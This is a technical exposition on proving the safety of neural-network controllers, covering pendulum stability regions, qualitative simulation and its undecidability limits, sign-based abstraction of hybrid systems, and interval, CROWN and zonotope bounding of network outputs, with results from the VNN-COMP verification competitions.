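
u = ReLU(4φ + 1) − ReLU(4φ − 1) − 1

Between −0.25 and 0.25 radians, the output equals 4φ. Beyond that range it stays at 1 or −1, the most the motor can deliver. The output doesn't depend on speed, so the network meets the speed condition.

The sign condition only needs to be checked at positive angles, since negative ones mirror them. Up to 0.25 radians, the push of 4φ exceeds gravity's 2 sin φ, because sin φ is less than φ. Above 0.25, the push is 1, which exceeds 2 sin φ until sin φ reaches one half. The limit angle is therefore 30°, or 0.524 radians, beyond which gravity is stronger than the motor.

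The rod must never reach 30°, so the next step is to find how much energy the controller can contain. For a rod at rest at the limit angle, V is

2(0.25)² + (0.524 − 0.25) − 2(1 − cos 30°) = 0.125 + 0.274 − 0.268 = 0.131

A rod that starts within 30° of upright with V below 0.131 stays within that range, because V would have to reach at least 0.131 for the rod to cross 30°, and V never rises. Any friction that fits the model then brings the rod to rest upright. If the rod passes through upright at speed v, V is v²/2, so its speed there must be below √(2 × 0.131), or about 0.51 radians per second.

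This calculation needs only an upper bound on k. If the modeller knows only that k is at most 2.2, the limit angle shrinks to about 27° and the top speed to about 0.46 radians per second. The region calculated for k = 2.2 is also safe for every smaller k, because weaker gravity leaves more of the motor's push to hold the rod back.

The derivation assumes that the command changes continuously with the angle. If the motor instead holds each command for 0.05 seconds, as in the competition, the command is on average 0.025 seconds out of date. Near upright, this delay has about the same effect as an extra push of 0.1v along the motion. Without friction, small swings grow by about 5% a second. Friction stronger than about 0.1v cancels the effect, but a proof for the real control loop has to include the control period.

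### Where the published region is too large

Kuipers and Ramamoorthy describe the Balance region by an ellipse,

(φ/φ_max)² + (v/v_max)² ≤ 1

where φ_max is the limit angle and v_max is the top speed at upright. They conclude from their lemma that the rod can't leave this region. For the two-neuron network, it can.

Suppose the rod is at 0.25 radians and moving outward at 0.44 radians per second. The left side of the inequality is 0.23 + 0.74 = 0.97, so this state lies inside the ellipse. However, V is 0.160 (0.097 from the motion and 0.063 from the integral), which exceeds the 0.131 that the controller can contain. Without friction, the rod reaches 30° still moving at about 0.24 radians per second and then falls. Friction of 0.01v, the amount in Kuipers and Ramamoorthy's example, would remove at most 0.0012 from V before the rod reaches 30°.

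The lemma does not prevent this because it covers only motions that stay within the region, and the ellipse does not keep them there. The ellipse is safe for the rule in their own example, where the push is proportional to the angle, as long as the motor can supply that push up to φ_max. The net force pulling the rod back then grows faster than the angle, so the ellipse lies inside the curve on which V equals its limit. The two-neuron network reaches the motor's limit at less than half of φ_max, and from there the net force falls to zero. Ramamoorthy and Kuipers later replaced the ellipse with the curve of constant V, which gives the correct boundary in both cases.

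### Learning within the conditions

The two conditions leave most of the controller's behaviour open, including how quickly it rights the rod and how much effort it uses. Ramamoorthy and Kuipers used a numerical optimiser to determine the rest. Their controller for the Balance region was kφ plus two S-shaped curves, one depending on the angle and the other on the speed. Because kφ is always larger in magnitude than k sin φ, every positive setting of the curves meets both conditions while the motor is within its limit.

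They scored each controller in simulation on how far the pendulum strayed from its target and how much effort the motor used, with lower scores being better. The S-shaped controller scored 480.6, compared with 513.7 for the best one made of straight-line rules, and its peak effort was 12.4, compared with 23.3. In another simulation, they updated the command every 0.05 seconds and randomly replaced about half of the commands with zero. The controller still righted the pendulum, but more slowly.

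Ramamoorthy and Kuipers suggest that neural networks could be designed in the same way. *Structured Neural-PI Control for Networked Systems* (2022) describes a suitable building block, a network whose output always increases with its input and is zero at zero. The paper proves that such networks can approximate any bounded, strictly increasing function that passes through zero and has a limited slope. A controller could add the outputs of two such networks, one for the angle and one for the speed, to kφ. It would then meet both conditions whatever parameter values training produced, again within the motor's limit. With an ordinary network, the engineer has to check the conditions after training by bounding its output over whole ranges of angles and speeds.

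Other researchers use qualitative models to make learning faster. Wiley, Bratko and Sammut (2017), in *A Machine Learning System for Controlling a Rescue Robot*, worked with a tracked robot that has movable flippers. To climb a high step, it has to reverse up to the step and raise its body with the flippers. A person first drove the robot more or less at random. One program learned relations from the recordings, such as "as the flipper angle increases, the body angle increases", and another learned where each relation holds. A planner based on QSIM then found a sequence of actions, and the robot found the exact angles and speeds by trial and error within the ranges the plan allowed.

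The robot needed 104 trials on average to learn to climb the step. Wiley and colleagues then added the data from those trials to the original recordings and repeated the process. This time the robot needed 31 trials on average, and the climb took 25.1 seconds instead of 32.7. They estimate that plain trial-and-error learning might take thousands of trials, enough to break the robot, but did not test this. The first round also used 250 handmade examples, because the random driving data had led to very long plans.

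Šoberl and Žabkar (2023), in *Qualitatively Constrained Control Policy Learning*, compared their method with DDPG, a standard deep-learning method from 2015, on a simulated pendulum attached to a moving cart. Their program learned a usable qualitative model from 900 measurements, or 18 seconds of motion. It first planned to lift the pendulum directly. When that failed for lack of momentum, it found a plan that swung the pendulum back first. It needed at most about 50 training episodes to reach the performance that DDPG reached after about 150. Šoberl and Bratko (2025), in *Qualitative Control Learning Can Be Much Faster than Reinforcement Learning*, report a larger advantage in balancing a pole on a cart, where their method needed at least 100 times less data than the usual reinforcement-learning methods.

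These gains in speed come without a guarantee, since a learned qualitative model can be wrong where data are scarce. Šoberl and Žabkar's first model put one boundary at about 93.5° from upright instead of 90°, so between those two angles it predicted the wrong direction for the effect of a push on the cart. They also let their planner use only transitions that the program had already observed. This keeps the planner from pursuing spurious plans, but a proof has to cover every possible transition.

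## What to do when the qualitative model gives no verdict

A proof has to cover every branch of the tree that QSIM builds. Sometimes there are too many branches to cover, and sometimes a branch ends in a failure that no real machine could have. According to de Jong, these two problems seriously compromised the use of qualitative simulation in science and engineering, and interest in it declined after the early 1990s. Later researchers dealt with both problems by putting some numbers back into the model or by tracking more informative quantities.

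### Why the tree branches

Multiplying two signs always gives a definite sign, but adding a positive quantity to a negative one can give a positive, zero or negative result. Whenever the pendulum leans one way and its motor pushes the other, the simulator therefore has to continue with all three possibilities.

The possibilities multiply with the number of variables. If a machine has several independent joints in this situation, each with three possibilities, there are 9 combinations for two joints, 27 for three and 59,049 for ten. These counts are for a single moment, and each combination can branch again later.

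Many of the branches in a simulation tree represent real behaviours, because one qualitative model covers many machines that behave differently. *Scaling Up in Size and Knowledge* attributes the largest trees, some of them infinite, to real behaviours rather than spurious ones. Merging branches or simulating parts of the machine separately makes a tree smaller, but neither can determine a sign that the model leaves unknown.

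### Behaviours that no machine can show

De Kleer and Brown conjectured in 1984 that simulators of this kind predict only behaviours that some real system could show. *The Limits of Qualitative Simulation* (Kuipers, 1985) showed that they also predict spurious ones, because they work locally, checking one step and one constraint at a time. They can't detect, for example, that a frictionless spring has gained energy over a whole cycle.

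A single constraint can also allow a spurious state. If A + Z = A, then Z must be zero, but the sign rules accept a positive A and a positive Z because the sum of two positives is positive. Peter Struss pointed this out in 1990.

Finding a spurious behaviour usually leads to a way of removing it, because showing that it is spurious requires a proof that it contradicts the model, and a programmer can turn that proof into a new filter. *Causes of Ineradicable Spurious Predictions in Qualitative Simulation* (Yılmaz and Say, 2006) lists several filters that researchers developed this way, including one that compares kinetic energies and removes the false oscillations of the spring. These filters left open whether adding more would eventually remove every spurious behaviour.

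### Why no simulator removes them all

Cem Say and Levent Akın proved in 2003 that any sound simulator that accepts the same models as QSIM and describes behaviours in the same terms will predict a spurious behaviour for some model. This includes any future version of QSIM that meets those conditions.

Yılmaz and Say then asked whether a simpler modelling language would avoid the problem, and found that even some languages with very few features have it. Their results use operating regions, which are parts of a model with their own constraints, much like the modes of a hybrid system. Each row of the table describes a language for which no simulator can be both sound and free of spurious predictions.

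| Constraints allowed | Operating regions | Further restriction |
|---|---|---|
| addition, constancy | several | none |
| addition, multiplication, constancy | several | exact starting values, no negative numbers |
| addition, constancy, rate of change | several | no variable may jump |
| addition, multiplication, constancy, rate of change | one | none |

None of these languages includes M+, the "some increasing function" constraint that is most typical of qualitative models.

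The proofs for several regions turn a computer program into a qualitative model. The program runs on a simple computer whose registers hold whole numbers. Each instruction sets a register to zero, adds one to a register, or jumps to another instruction if two registers are equal. These instructions are enough to compute anything an ordinary computer can. No algorithm can determine, for every such program, whether it eventually stops, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

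In the basic version of the proof, each instruction becomes an operating region. A clock variable rises from 0 to 1 in each region, and the model then moves to the region for the next instruction. In an "add one" region, the register's variable rises with the clock and so ends one unit higher. Constraints can also fix exact numbers. A positive constant that satisfies ONE × ONE = ONE must be 1, so ONE + ONE is 2.

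To complete their model of a program, Yılmaz and Say add a constant S that equals 1 everywhere, and require S to be 0 in the region that represents the end of the program. If the program stops, S would have to be both 1 and 0, so no real system fits the model. If the program runs forever, the model has exactly one behaviour. A sound simulator that never predicted spurious behaviours would therefore have to reject the starting state exactly when the program stops, which would solve the halting problem, and that is impossible.

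The proof for a single region uses a different undecidable problem, whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. A model can produce the wave sin(Xt) from the equation of a spring. This wave is zero at time π exactly when X is a whole number, so the model can restrict its constants to whole numbers that solve the polynomial equation.

These proofs leave open whether one simulator could at least remove every behaviour that someone can prove spurious. *Provably Spurious Qualitative Simulation Predictions That Just Won’t Go Away* (Taşdemir and Say, 2007) showed that no sound simulator can do this if it must begin its output within a finite time and never retract what it has printed.

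Their argument resembles Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any such simulator Q, they construct a model that contains a simulation of Q analysing that same model. If Q rejects the model, the model ends normally, so it was consistent and Q was wrong to reject it. A sound simulator can't make that mistake, so Q must accept the model. The model then enters a contradictory region, which makes the accepted behaviour spurious. Many other simulators could run this model, reach the contradiction and reject it, but each of them would fail in the same way on a model built to simulate it.

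Taşdemir and Say also found infinitely many contradictory models that don't use this self-reference but still take exponential time to reject. A simulator with a practical time limit will therefore fail to reject some of them.

None of this weakens a proof of safety, since spurious behaviours can only turn a "verified" into an "unknown". The theorems also don't show that a typical model of a tank or a pendulum has spurious behaviours that nobody can remove. Yılmaz and Say note that nobody would use a qualitative simulator on models as exact as the ones in their proofs, and that a better filter could remove the spurious behaviours that trouble users in practice. An engineer who gets an "unknown" therefore has good reason to add information and try again, though this may not work.

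### Adding numerical ranges

Numerical ranges can settle a sign that the qualitative model leaves open. Suppose a tank's inflow is between 6 and 7 litres a minute and its outflow is between 4 and 5. The net inflow is then between 1 and 3 litres a minute, so the water is rising, and the branches in which it falls or stays level can be ruled out.

Q2, an extension of QSIM, attaches a numerical range to each landmark and uses the constraints to narrow it. *Qualitative and quantitative simulation* (Berleant and Kuipers, 1997) gives an example of addition that we can apply to the tank. The inflow starts with the range 0 to 7, the outflow with 4 to 6 and the net flow with 2 to 5. The inflow is the sum of the other two, so it must be at least 4 + 2 = 6. The net flow can then be at most 7 − 4 = 3, and the outflow at most 7 − 2 = 5. This narrows the inflow to 6 to 7, the outflow to 4 to 5 and the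 net flow to 2 to 3.

Q2 uses the mean value theorem to connect two moments. Between neighbouring time points in the tree, each rate of change only rises, only falls or stays constant, so its average lies between its values at the two ends. If the time points are far apart, those values can differ greatly, and the range for the average is then wide.

Q3 reduces this problem by inserting extra time points. Berleant and Kuipers tested it on a rocket fired straight up at 3,000 to 3,300 metres per second, with no air resistance. The qualitative tree allows the rocket to fall back or to escape from the Earth, and Q2's ranges did not rule out escape. Q3 then added one state, 1,000 seconds after launch, which was enough to refute it:

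- An escaping rocket keeps rising and keeps slowing down. After 1,000 seconds it is at most 3.3 million metres up, or 9.67 million metres from the Earth's centre.
- Gravity at that distance is 3.99 × 10¹⁴ / (9.67 × 10⁶)², or about 4.27 metres per second squared. Nearer the Earth it is stronger.
- In 1,000 seconds, the rocket therefore loses at least 4,270 metres per second of upward speed, which is more than it had at launch.

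The rocket would already be falling, which contradicts the assumption that it keeps rising. Only the behaviour in which it falls back remains.

With 50 added states, Q3 put the rocket's greatest height between 470 and 646 kilometres. Solving the equation exactly gives 493 to 607 kilometres for the same range of launch speeds, so the computed range is correct but somewhat too wide. Berleant and Kuipers prove that, at any fixed time, the width of the computed ranges is at most

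K₁ · w + K₂ · h

where w measures the uncertainty in the starting state, h is the longest time step, and K₁ and K₂ are constants that depend on the system. Shorter steps reduce the second term, but only better knowledge of the starting state reduces the first.

Interval arithmetic itself causes some of the excess width. If X lies between 1 and 2, X − X is zero, but a program that treats the two occurrences of X as independent gets a range from −1 to 1. This is another kind of spurious result, and it can make a range too wide to determine a quantity's sign.

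NSIM replaces Q2's ranges at separate time points with curves that bound each variable at every moment. Kay and Kuipers (1992), in *Numerical Behavior Envelopes for Qualitative Models*, explain the method with two tanks, A and B, where A drains into B:

A' = c − f(A)

B' = f(A) − f(B)

Here c is the inflow to A, and f is an increasing function that gives the outflow for each amount of water. The modeller knows only that c lies between c_lo and c_hi, and that f lies between two known increasing functions, f_lo and f_hi. The smallest possible amount in A results from the smallest inflow and the largest outflow, and the largest amount from the opposite combination. The same reasoning for B gives four ordinary equations:

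A_lo' = c_lo − f_hi(A_lo)

A_hi' = c_hi − f_lo(A_hi)

B_lo' = f_lo(A_lo) − f_hi(B_lo)

B_hi' = f_hi(A_hi) − f_lo(B_hi)

When the lower curve for A touches the true amount, it is rising no faster than the true amount, so it can't cross above it. The corresponding argument holds for the other three curves. Solving these four equations once is enough to bound the amounts in every pair of tanks that fits the description.

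Kay and Kuipers used the method to find a simulated gasket leak in a vacuum chamber. Physicists had no practical theory of how gas sticks to the chamber walls and comes off again, so no exact model was available. With one pressure reading a minute, the program detected the leak after four readings, compared with nine when it used Q2 alone.

The bounding curves can also spread apart quickly if the model is too vague, so Kay and Kuipers keep only the values that both methods allow. They solve the bounding equations with a standard numerical method, which introduces small errors that a strict proof would also have to bound.

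Numerical ranges don't remove the theoretical limits. Yılmaz and Say's proofs also apply to simulators that combine signs with ranges.

### Tracking more informative expressions

A different remedy keeps the signs but applies them to better-chosen expressions. Take a spring with x' = v and v' = −x, where x is the position and v the speed. The signs of x and v alone can't show whether the swing is growing. Now consider the expression

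p = x² + v² − 1

For a frictionless spring with position x and velocity v, where x′ = v and v′ = −x, the expression p = x² + v² − 1 has rate of change 2xv − 2vx = 0, so p never changes sign. If p is negative at the start, the spring never swings as far as 1. Adding this expression rules out the growing swings that QSIM's local checks allow.

Ashish Tiwari and Gaurav Khanna proposed a systematic way to do this for hybrid systems in 2002. Tiwari and colleagues at SRI International, a research institute in California, later developed the approach in a tool called HybridSAL. It produces a finite model and passes it to a model checker, a program that searches all the states of such a model. The abstraction works as follows:

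1. List the polynomials in the equations of motion, the limits of each mode and the conditions for switching between modes.
2. Add the rate of change of each polynomial on the list, unless it is zero or a fixed multiple of one already there.
3. Stop when nothing new appears or when the list is long enough. Stopping early makes the model coarser but keeps it sound.
4. Describe each state by its mode and the sign of every polynomial, and delete the combinations of signs that no real numbers can produce.
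5. Allow a transition between two neighbouring states unless a proof rules it out.

Steps 4 and 5 need a decision procedure for real arithmetic, an algorithm that determines whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution. QSIM combines the signs of individual quantities by fixed rules, so it loses information about how their sizes are related. A decision procedure works with whole expressions and would show that Z must be zero if A + Z = A.

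### A thermostat that stays between 68 and 82

Tiwari's thermostat turns the heater on somewhere between 68 and 70 degrees and off somewhere between 80 and 82. We can model the temperature x with the laws that Gueuziec, Gallois and Boulanger give for a similar thermostat in *Qualitative Reasoning and Cyber-Physical Systems*.

| Heater | Rate of change of x | Direction between 68 and 82 | May switch | Must switch |
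|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | −x | falling | at 70 or below | at 68 |
| On | 100 − x | rising | at 80 or above | at 82 |

The switching conditions give four expressions: x − 68, x − 70, x − 80 and x − 82. With the heater off, the rate of change of each is −x, so we add −x to the list. The rate of change of −x is x, a fixed multiple of −x, so the list is complete. With the heater on, we add 100 − x instead, and the list is again complete.

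Five expressions have 3⁵ = 243 combinations of signs, but only 11 are possible in each mode. For example, x − 70 can't be negative while x − 80 is positive. The 11 are the five temperatures at which an expression is zero and the six intervals between and beyond them. With two modes, the model has 22 states.

Suppose the heater is off and the temperature is between 70 and 80. The temperature can only fall. The heater may come on anywhere between 70 and 68, and must come on at 68. The temperature can then only rise, at most to 82, where the heater must switch off. It then falls back through 80 into the range where it started, after which no new states can appear. The search is therefore complete. It has reached 14 of the 22 states, and the temperature is between 68 and 82 in all of them, so it will always stay in that range.

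The proof uses the heating and cooling laws only to show that the room cools when the heater is off and warms when it is on, so it applies to any room that does this between 68 and 82 degrees. It also covers every choice of switching points within the two bands, including those a learned controller makes.

"Must switch" is an assumption about the controller, and a real thermostat may not satisfy it, because it takes readings at intervals and could miss the moment when the temperature reaches 68. Suppose a network always selects "on" for readings of 70 or below and "off" for readings of 80 or above, and may select either in between. The worst case for cooling is a reading just above 70 followed by "off". After a control period of length d, the temperature has fallen to about 70e^(−d), which is at least 68 if d is at most ln(70/68), or 0.029. The same calculation for heating allows a longer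 period, up to 0.105, so the cooling limit applies. If the model's unit of time is an hour, the thermostat must take a reading at least every 104 seconds.

### The cost of exact answers

Alfred Tarski showed in the mid-twentieth century that a decision procedure for real arithmetic exists, but the worst-case time for deciding general statements grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. For n variables it grows roughly like 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ, which is 16 for two variables and about 4.3 billion for five. Checking only whether some state satisfies a list of conditions is easier, but the known methods still take exponential time in the worst case. The number of sign combinations also grows, from 243 for five expressions to about 3.5 billion for twenty, although a good program can discard many of them in groups.

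A faster procedure would still not settle every property. In 1995, Henzinger and three colleagues proved that reachability, the problem of whether a system can ever enter a given state, is undecidable even for some very simple hybrid systems. Several ordinary clocks and one stopwatch, a clock that the system can pause and restart, are enough to make it undecidable. The proof makes the system imitate a computer with counters, as in Yılmaz and Say's work.

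Tiwari's method makes the model finite so that the search always ends, but as a result it sometimes returns "unknown". The engineer can then add expressions and repeat the search, but there is no guarantee that a sufficient list of expressions exists or that anyone will find it.

The published examples are small. In 2023, Gueuziec and colleagues described a tool for engineered systems that builds on Tiwari's method and uses the widely available solver Z3 to check which states and transitions are possible. They applied it to a model of an oscillating chemical reaction with two modes and two continuous variables, and tracked five expressions. The tool found many possible cycles, all passing through both modes. Another example, an electronic oscillator, also has two variables.

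The tool needs numerical values for the constants in the equations, and a person has to decide how many rates of change to include. Signs alone did not show whether the chemical reaction settles down or keeps oscillating, so Gueuziec and colleagues added zones that indicate when the system is close to a boundary. A person also has to choose the width of these zones.

The tool's search for neighbouring states would need attention before anyone used the tool for proofs, because the search changes only one sign at a time. A system that passes through a point where two boundaries cross changes two signs at once, so the search could miss a real transition. The main proposed uses for the results are guiding numerical simulations and monitoring running systems, where such a gap matters less.

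### Why a neural network fits badly

The pendulum's equation contains a sine, but we can make it polynomial by treating s = sin φ and c = cos φ as extra variables. Their rates of change are s' = cv and c' = −sv, where v is the turning speed. The controller is harder to include in a polynomial model.

A single ReLU neuron is easy to describe in real arithmetic, but a network of many is harder to handle. If the 50 neurons in the competition's pendulum controller are ReLUs, they have 2⁵⁰ combinations of "on" and "off", or about 10¹⁵. Most of these can never occur, because the network has only two inputs. The 25 neurons in the first layer divide the plane of angles and speeds along 25 lines, which creates at most 326 regions. The second layer divides each region into at most 326 pieces, so the network's function has at most 106,276 flat pieces. A general procedure for polynomials doesn't use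 this structure, and the maximum number of pieces rises steeply with the number of inputs.

Other networks use neurons with smooth S-shaped activation functions, which contain exponentials and so fall outside polynomial arithmetic. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie extended Tarski's result to exponentials in 1996, but their proof assumes Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven claim in number theory, and did not provide a practical tool.

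Holding each command fixed for a control period helps with part of the problem. The command is constant between two readings, so the network drops out of the equations of motion and matters only when the controller computes the next command. For that step, a proof about the plant can often use a guaranteed range for the command over each region of angles and speeds instead of the network's exact formula.

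## Bounding what the neural network can output

A proof about a controlled machine has to cover every command the network could give within a region of angles and speeds. Under the pendulum's sign condition, for example, the motor's push must exceed gravity's at every lean up to the limit angle. A person can check this for the two-neuron controller by reading its formula, but a network with hundreds of weights needs a program. The small controller is still useful for seeing how such programs work and where they lose precision. Its output is

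u(φ) = ReLU(4φ + 1) − ReLU(4φ − 1) − 1

The network's output is u = A − B − 1, where A and B are the outputs of the two neurons. As the angle φ increases from 0.1 to 0.3 radians, u rises from 0.4 to 1, reaching 1 at 0.25 radians and staying there. Over the same range, gravity's pull, 2 sin φ, rises from 0.20 to 0.59. The task is to prove that u is larger than gravity's pull at every angle in this range.

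### Passing ranges through the layers

A feedforward network is a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x and computes z = Wx + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of biases. Every layer except the last then applies ReLU to each entry of z and passes the results to the next layer.

Interval propagation replaces each number with a range from l to h. The smallest possible weighted sum uses the low end of the range where a weight is positive and the high end where it is negative. If W⁺ holds the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, the bounds are

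lowest z = W⁺l + W⁻h + b

highest z = W⁺h + W⁻l + b

ReLU never decreases, so the program applies it to both ends of the range.

For leans of 0.1 to 0.3, the input to A is between 1.4 and 2.2, and so is A. The input to B is between −0.6 and 0.2, so B is between 0 and 0.2. The output is therefore between 1.4 − 0.2 − 1 = 0.2 and 2.2 − 0 − 1 = 1.2.

This range is correct but wider than necessary. Its lower end combines the smallest A, which occurs at 0.1 radians, with the largest B, which occurs at 0.3. Interval propagation ignores that both neurons receive the same angle.

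The check fails because 0.2 is less than 0.59. It would fail even with the exact range, since 0.4 is also less than 0.59. A single range for the whole region leaves out the fact that the smallest outputs occur where gravity is weakest.

### Splitting the input

Interval propagation costs only about twice as much as running the network once, so a program can afford to repeat it on smaller regions. Splitting the example at 0.2 radians is enough:

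| Leans | Lowest possible output | Highest value of 2 sin φ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.397 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.591 | 0.009 |

Smaller leans are harder to verify. Below 0.25 radians the output is 4φ, so a piece from a to b passes only if 4a exceeds 2 sin b, which limits b to slightly more than twice a. The pieces therefore have to shrink as they approach zero, and no finite number of them reaches it.

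For larger leans, between 0.3 and 0.5 radians, the true output is exactly 1, but interval propagation gives a range of 0.2 to 1.8 because it doesn't account for the increases in A and B cancelling out. Close to 0.5, the pieces have to be narrower than about 0.01 radians.

Splitting also takes more computation as the number of inputs grows. Ten pieces per input make 100 boxes for a network with two inputs and a million for one with six. Everett describes a way to avoid some of this work. The program first runs the network on random inputs to find part of the true output range. It then stops splitting any box whose computed range already lies within that part, since refining the box further could not shrink the overall range.

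### Linear relaxation

CROWN, a method that Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, bounds the output with linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. For any box of inputs, it finds coefficients such that

p·x + q ≤ u(x) ≤ r·x + s

The only obstacle is the bend in each ReLU. If a neuron's input z is never negative in the box, the neuron returns z, and if z is never positive, it returns 0. When z can have either sign, with l < 0 < h, two straight lines enclose the bend:

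m·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l)

The slope m can be any number from 0 to 1. To get a lower bound on the output, the program works backwards from the last layer. It replaces each neuron with its lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative.

In the example, A is always on, so it equals 4φ + 1. The input to B ranges from −0.6 to 0.2, so B is at most 0.25z + 0.15. Substituting z = 4φ − 1 turns this into φ − 0.1. The output is therefore at least

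(4φ + 1) − (φ − 0.1) − 1 = 3φ + 0.1

Since 2 sin φ is less than 2φ, the margin is more than φ + 0.1. This is at least 0.2 throughout the region, so no splitting is necessary.

The same calculation works over the whole range from 0 to 0.5 radians, where B is at most 2φ. The output is therefore at least 4φ − 2φ = 2φ, which exceeds 2 sin φ at every positive lean. A single relaxation is enough to prove this inequality, which interval propagation could not do with any finite number of pieces.

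The upper bound depends on the choice of the slope m. For φ between 0.1 and 0.3 radians, m = 0 bounds the output by 4φ, which reaches 1.2, while m = 1 bounds it by 1, the exact maximum. A later version of the method, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes automatically.

Linear relaxation discards the exact shape of the bend. In the example, the upper line for B is up to 0.15 too high. In a deep network, the lines in each layer depend on ranges computed for earlier layers, so the slack accumulates. Wider input regions also make the lines fit less closely.

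### Zonotopes

A zonotope represents every quantity as a centre plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1, and quantities with a common cause share an unknown. The lean becomes φ = 0.2 + 0.1e, so the input to A is 1.8 + 0.4e and the input to B is −0.2 + 0.4e. Because both contain the same e, their changes can cancel when the program subtracts one from the other.

At a bend, the usual zonotope method encloses ReLU between two parallel lines of slope h/(h − l) and adds a new unknown for the position between them. B becomes 0.025 + 0.1e + 0.075f, where f is the new unknown, and the output is

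u = 0.775 + 0.3e − 0.075f

This lies between 0.4 and 1.15. In terms of φ, its lower edge is again 3φ + 0.1, so the check succeeds. The upper edge is looser than the best linear relaxation because the two lines must be parallel. The method also treats f as independent of e, although the lean determines both.

The table compares the methods on the example, where the true range is 0.4 to 1. The last column gives the approximate number of multiplications for a network with L layers of n neurons each. Running such a network once takes Ln² multiplications.

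| Method | Computed range | Check without splitting | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.2 to 1.2 | fails | 2Ln² |
| Linear relaxation, best slopes | 0.4 to 1 | succeeds | L²n³ for each choice of slopes |
| Zonotope | 0.4 to 1.15 | succeeds | up to L²n³/2 |

For a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons, linear relaxation takes about 10,000 times as much arithmetic as running the network. For the small controllers in this field, both take negligible computation.

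### From slopes to qualitative statements

Using a qualitative model requires knowing whether the command rises or falls as each measurement increases. Bounds on the network's partial derivatives can establish this. The derivative of a ReLU network is a product of its weight matrices, with each neuron contributing a factor of 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. If the program can't determine whether a neuron is on or off, it uses the range from 0 to 1 as that neuron's factor and multiplies the matrices using interval arithmetic.

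In the example, A and B each have a slope of 4 when on and 0 when off, and the output's slope is A's minus B's. Between 0.1 and 0.3 radians, A is on and B may be on or off, so each straight piece of the output has a slope of either 0 or 4. Because the output is also continuous, it never decreases over this range, even at the corners where the pieces meet.

Over the range from −0.5 to 0.5, either neuron may be on or off, so the computed slope lies between −4 and 4, which does not determine its sign. Splitting the range at zero gives a tighter bound. B is off at every negative lean and A is on at every positive one, so the slope is between 0 and 4 on both halves.

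The result, "the command never decreases as the lean increases", is a statement about direction like those in a QDE. It is slightly weaker than M+, which requires a smooth function with a positive slope. A modeller could set landmarks at −0.25 and 0.25, use M+ between them and treat the command as constant outside them. For the pendulum's speed condition, the program would instead bound the command's derivative with respect to speed. A lower bound of zero proves the condition, and because of friction a slightly negative bound can also be enough.

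Knowing the direction also makes ranges easy to compute. If the output never decreases as the lean increases, running the network at the two ends of a region gives the output's exact range over that region. With several inputs, running it at two opposite corners of the box is enough, provided the direction is known for every input.

Some networks are designed so that each input can move the output in only one direction, which then doesn't need to be verified. If every weight is zero or positive and every neuron's function is increasing, the output can't decrease when an input increases, whatever the exact weights after training. To make the output fall as a particular input rises, the designer reverses that input's sign.

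The restriction costs flexibility. A ReLU network with no negative weights can only represent convex functions, whose slope never decreases. The two-neuron controller flattens out at 0.25 radians, so it isn't one of these, even though its output never decreases. Adding neurons that bend the other way, such as min(z, 0), solves this problem:

u(φ) = 1 + min(ReLU(4φ + 1) − 2, 0)

This is the same controller with only positive weights. No such change helps when the task requires the command to increase with speed in some states and decrease with it in others. To swing up a hanging pendulum, the motor has to push in the direction of motion, so its command must decrease with speed during the swing-up. A network built to satisfy the speed condition everywhere could balance the pendulum but not swing it up.

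Other fields also need guarantees about the direction in which a network's output changes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one benchmark for computer systems, in which certain networks must give a larger output for a larger input, and another for networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts. The 2026 contest added 50 problems under the name "monotonic ACAS Xu", after a collision-avoidance system for drones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools found a violation in every one. The organisers had not yet received a description of the exact property, but the result is a reason to check the direction in which a trained network's output changes rather than assume it.

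### Why exact answers can take exponential time

A program can also split on a neuron instead of an input. In the example, it could treat "B off" and "B on" as separate cases. The output is exactly 4φ in the first case and exactly 1 in the second, so the bounds lose no precision. But with k neurons that could each be on or off, there may be 2ᵏ cases.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes sound methods from complete ones, which report a violation only if there is one. For ReLU networks, splitting on every undecided neuron gives a complete method, given enough time. Exact verification of these networks is NP-complete, and no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

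One of the competition's benchmarks shows why exact verification is hard. It turns logic puzzles, each made of clauses such as "a or not b or c", into ReLU networks. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(b − a − c) returns 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. Other neurons detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. A verifier can then determine whether some input makes every clause true by checking which outputs the network can produce, so a fast exact verifier would solve all such puzzles quickly.

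This applies to the worst case, and many practical cases are much easier. In 2026, four tools solved all 100 of these puzzles, some of which had up to 100 variables, under time limits averaging about 100 seconds.

The best tools use an approach called branch and bound. They compute linear bounds for the whole region, which are quick to compute, stop if those prove the property, and otherwise split on an input or a neuron and repeat. Results on the 186 ACAS Xu problems show the gain from splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, proved 54 properties, while the best tools proved 139 and found violations in the other 47.

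### What the competition tools solve

A typical problem in the Verification of Neural Networks Competition gives a box of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and the tool has to prove that the condition holds for every input in the box or find one for which it fails. Most problems concern a network on its own, but a few benchmarks include a model of the plant. In the quadrotor problems in the table below, that model is a small neural network trained to imitate the quadrotor's motion.

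In 2026 the main track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108. Its developers built it in two months using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, solving 2,575 problems in 16 benchmarks, but the two years' problems differ too much for the counts to measure progress.

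| 2026 benchmark | Kind of network | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | fully connected | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
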